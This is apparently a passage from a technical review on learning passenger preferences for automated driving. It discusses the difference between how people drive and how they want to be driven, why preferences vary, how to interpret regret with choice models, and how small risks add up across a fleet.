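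On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012), though most thought they were choosing their own. The defensiveness of the style they believed was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with that of their actual driving.

The study was small, and 12 of the participants were aged 18 to 24. Participants chose among only four driving styles, in a stationary simulator. In one of the four driving tasks, they preferred, on average, a more aggressive style than their own, because several had driven more defensively than any of the other styles on offer.

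This difference between driving and being driven can make a measured regret of zero misleading. Suppose a woman drives as if k were 1 but wants k = 2 as a passenger. A car that learns k = 1 perfectly from her demonstrations has no regret under the weights that explain her driving. Its regret under the weights she wants as a passenger averages 1.2 per scene in scenes A to D.

Haselberger and colleagues also included a replay of each participant's own driving. Average comfort ratings were 8.40 for the passive style, 7.92 for the lane-centre style, 7.06 for the replay and 5.80 for a sporty style. Some participants preferred their own driving, but most preferred the passive style. A replay may include the driver's small steering corrections, so part of the difference could come from smoothness rather than caution.

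Studies differ on which driving style users prefer. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites two studies in favour of a style like the driver's own and two in which all drivers preferred a more defensive one. It criticises the common practice of scoring a personalised system by how well it copies manual driving, and recommends learning from the driver's interventions and other feedback while the system is driving.

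*MAVERIC* (2023) offers a compromise in which the system learns the user's own driving style and can then make the car more or less aggressive than that. The size of the adjustment would have to vary from person to person, since *MAVERIC* also cites a finding that aggressive drivers preferred defensive driving even more strongly than others did.

Asking a person to choose between trajectories avoids the problem in principle, because she judges the car as a passenger would. But in most experiments she watches a short clip on a screen and doesn't feel the braking or cornering.

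### One passenger has one stable reward

A reward learned from several people's data may fit none of them. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026) describes how a single reward fitted to drivers with conflicting styles tends to become an arbitrary average or to favour one style. In Koev's method, the designer chooses how considerate the car should be towards other vehicles and steers the learned reward towards that choice. This makes the outcome less arbitrary but replaces the passengers' judgement with the designer's. Koev tested the method on synthetic drivers, whose styles may be easier to separate than those of real drivers.

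Passengers differ in ways that matter for the reward. In Haselberger and colleagues' study, men found the passive style significantly more relaxing than women did, while women rated the sporty style higher than men did. Participants who described themselves as anxious drivers trusted the system less, although the correlation was weak (−0.24).

One person's preferences also vary. Basu and colleagues found that the difference between people's own driving style and the style they preferred depended on the driving task. In *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajednia, Akash and colleagues name trust in the car as another influence. A reward can account for the task through additional features. Trust is harder to handle because it probably changes with experience, so a reward learned on a passenger's first ride may be out of date by her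 twentieth.

Suppose a passenger has k = 2 on half of her trips and k = 1 on the other half, when she is late. A car that learned k = 2 on a calm day loses nothing on calm days, but it loses an average of 0.4 per scene in A to D when she is late. No single learned k brings the average over both kinds of trip below about 0.14. If the car can identify the kind of trip, it can reduce the loss to zero.

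The system of Wang and colleagues combines a long-term profile of the driver with short-term instructions to drive conservatively, neutrally or aggressively. People who watched clips judged that it followed these instructions better than two earlier systems did, but they did not judge whether they would have enjoyed the ride.

### How much regret would a passenger notice?

A range-normalised regret of 0.2 could be a barely perceptible loss or a frightening one, because the range differs from scene to scene. Absolute regret is easier to interpret if the experimenter has fitted the length of the weight vector to a person's choices. The choice model then predicts how often she would pick the better trajectory over the one the car drove.

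| Absolute regret | Example | Chance of picking the better trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | | 52% |
| 0.3 | Scene E, car with k = 1.7 | 57% |
| 1 | Scene A, car with k = 1 | 73% |
| 3.8 | Scene D, car with k = 1 | 98% |

Psychologists often call a difference noticeable if people identify it correctly 75% of the time, which here corresponds to a regret of about 1.1. But that threshold is for someone who sees both trajectories. A passenger experiences only one, so the regret would probably have to be larger before she realised that the car could have done better.

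People can also feel a difference they can't identify. After Haselberger and colleagues' study, 15% of participants said they had clearly perceived differences in how the styles reacted to oncoming traffic, and 20% had perceived none. Yet participants felt significantly more relaxed with some styles than with others. When they had to name the style after each ride, they recognised the sporty one 80% of the time but the lane-centre one 34% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four labels. Asking passengers whether they noticed anything wrong would therefore miss some of the discomfort.

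Physical measurements could make regret more concrete. *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort* (2025) compares the accelerations that passengers experienced with different drivers. In the same car, one driver covered a section of the route in 300 seconds with abrupt manoeuvres, and a calmer driver took 100 seconds longer. If the learned reward includes travel time, the experimenter can divide the absolute regret by the weight on one second of travel and report the loss as an equivalent delay. A passenger or carmaker can judge a loss equivalent to 20 seconds of delay more easily than a regret of 0.05.

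Other road users may notice problems that the passenger doesn't. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) recorded how safe human drivers felt, moment by moment, as an automated car merged in front of them. One driver complained of "abrupt speed changes, non-predictable driving behaviour". The passenger's regret includes other drivers' discomfort only to the extent that she cares about it.

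What passengers notice is the wrong standard for safety, because risks too small for them to notice can add up across a fleet. Suppose a crash reduces reward by 100,000, and the car accepts an extra crash risk of one in a million each time it merges. The expected regret is 0.1 per merge, and under the choice model a passenger would pick the safer merge only 52% of the time. A fleet that made ten million such merges a day would cause about ten additional crashes a day.
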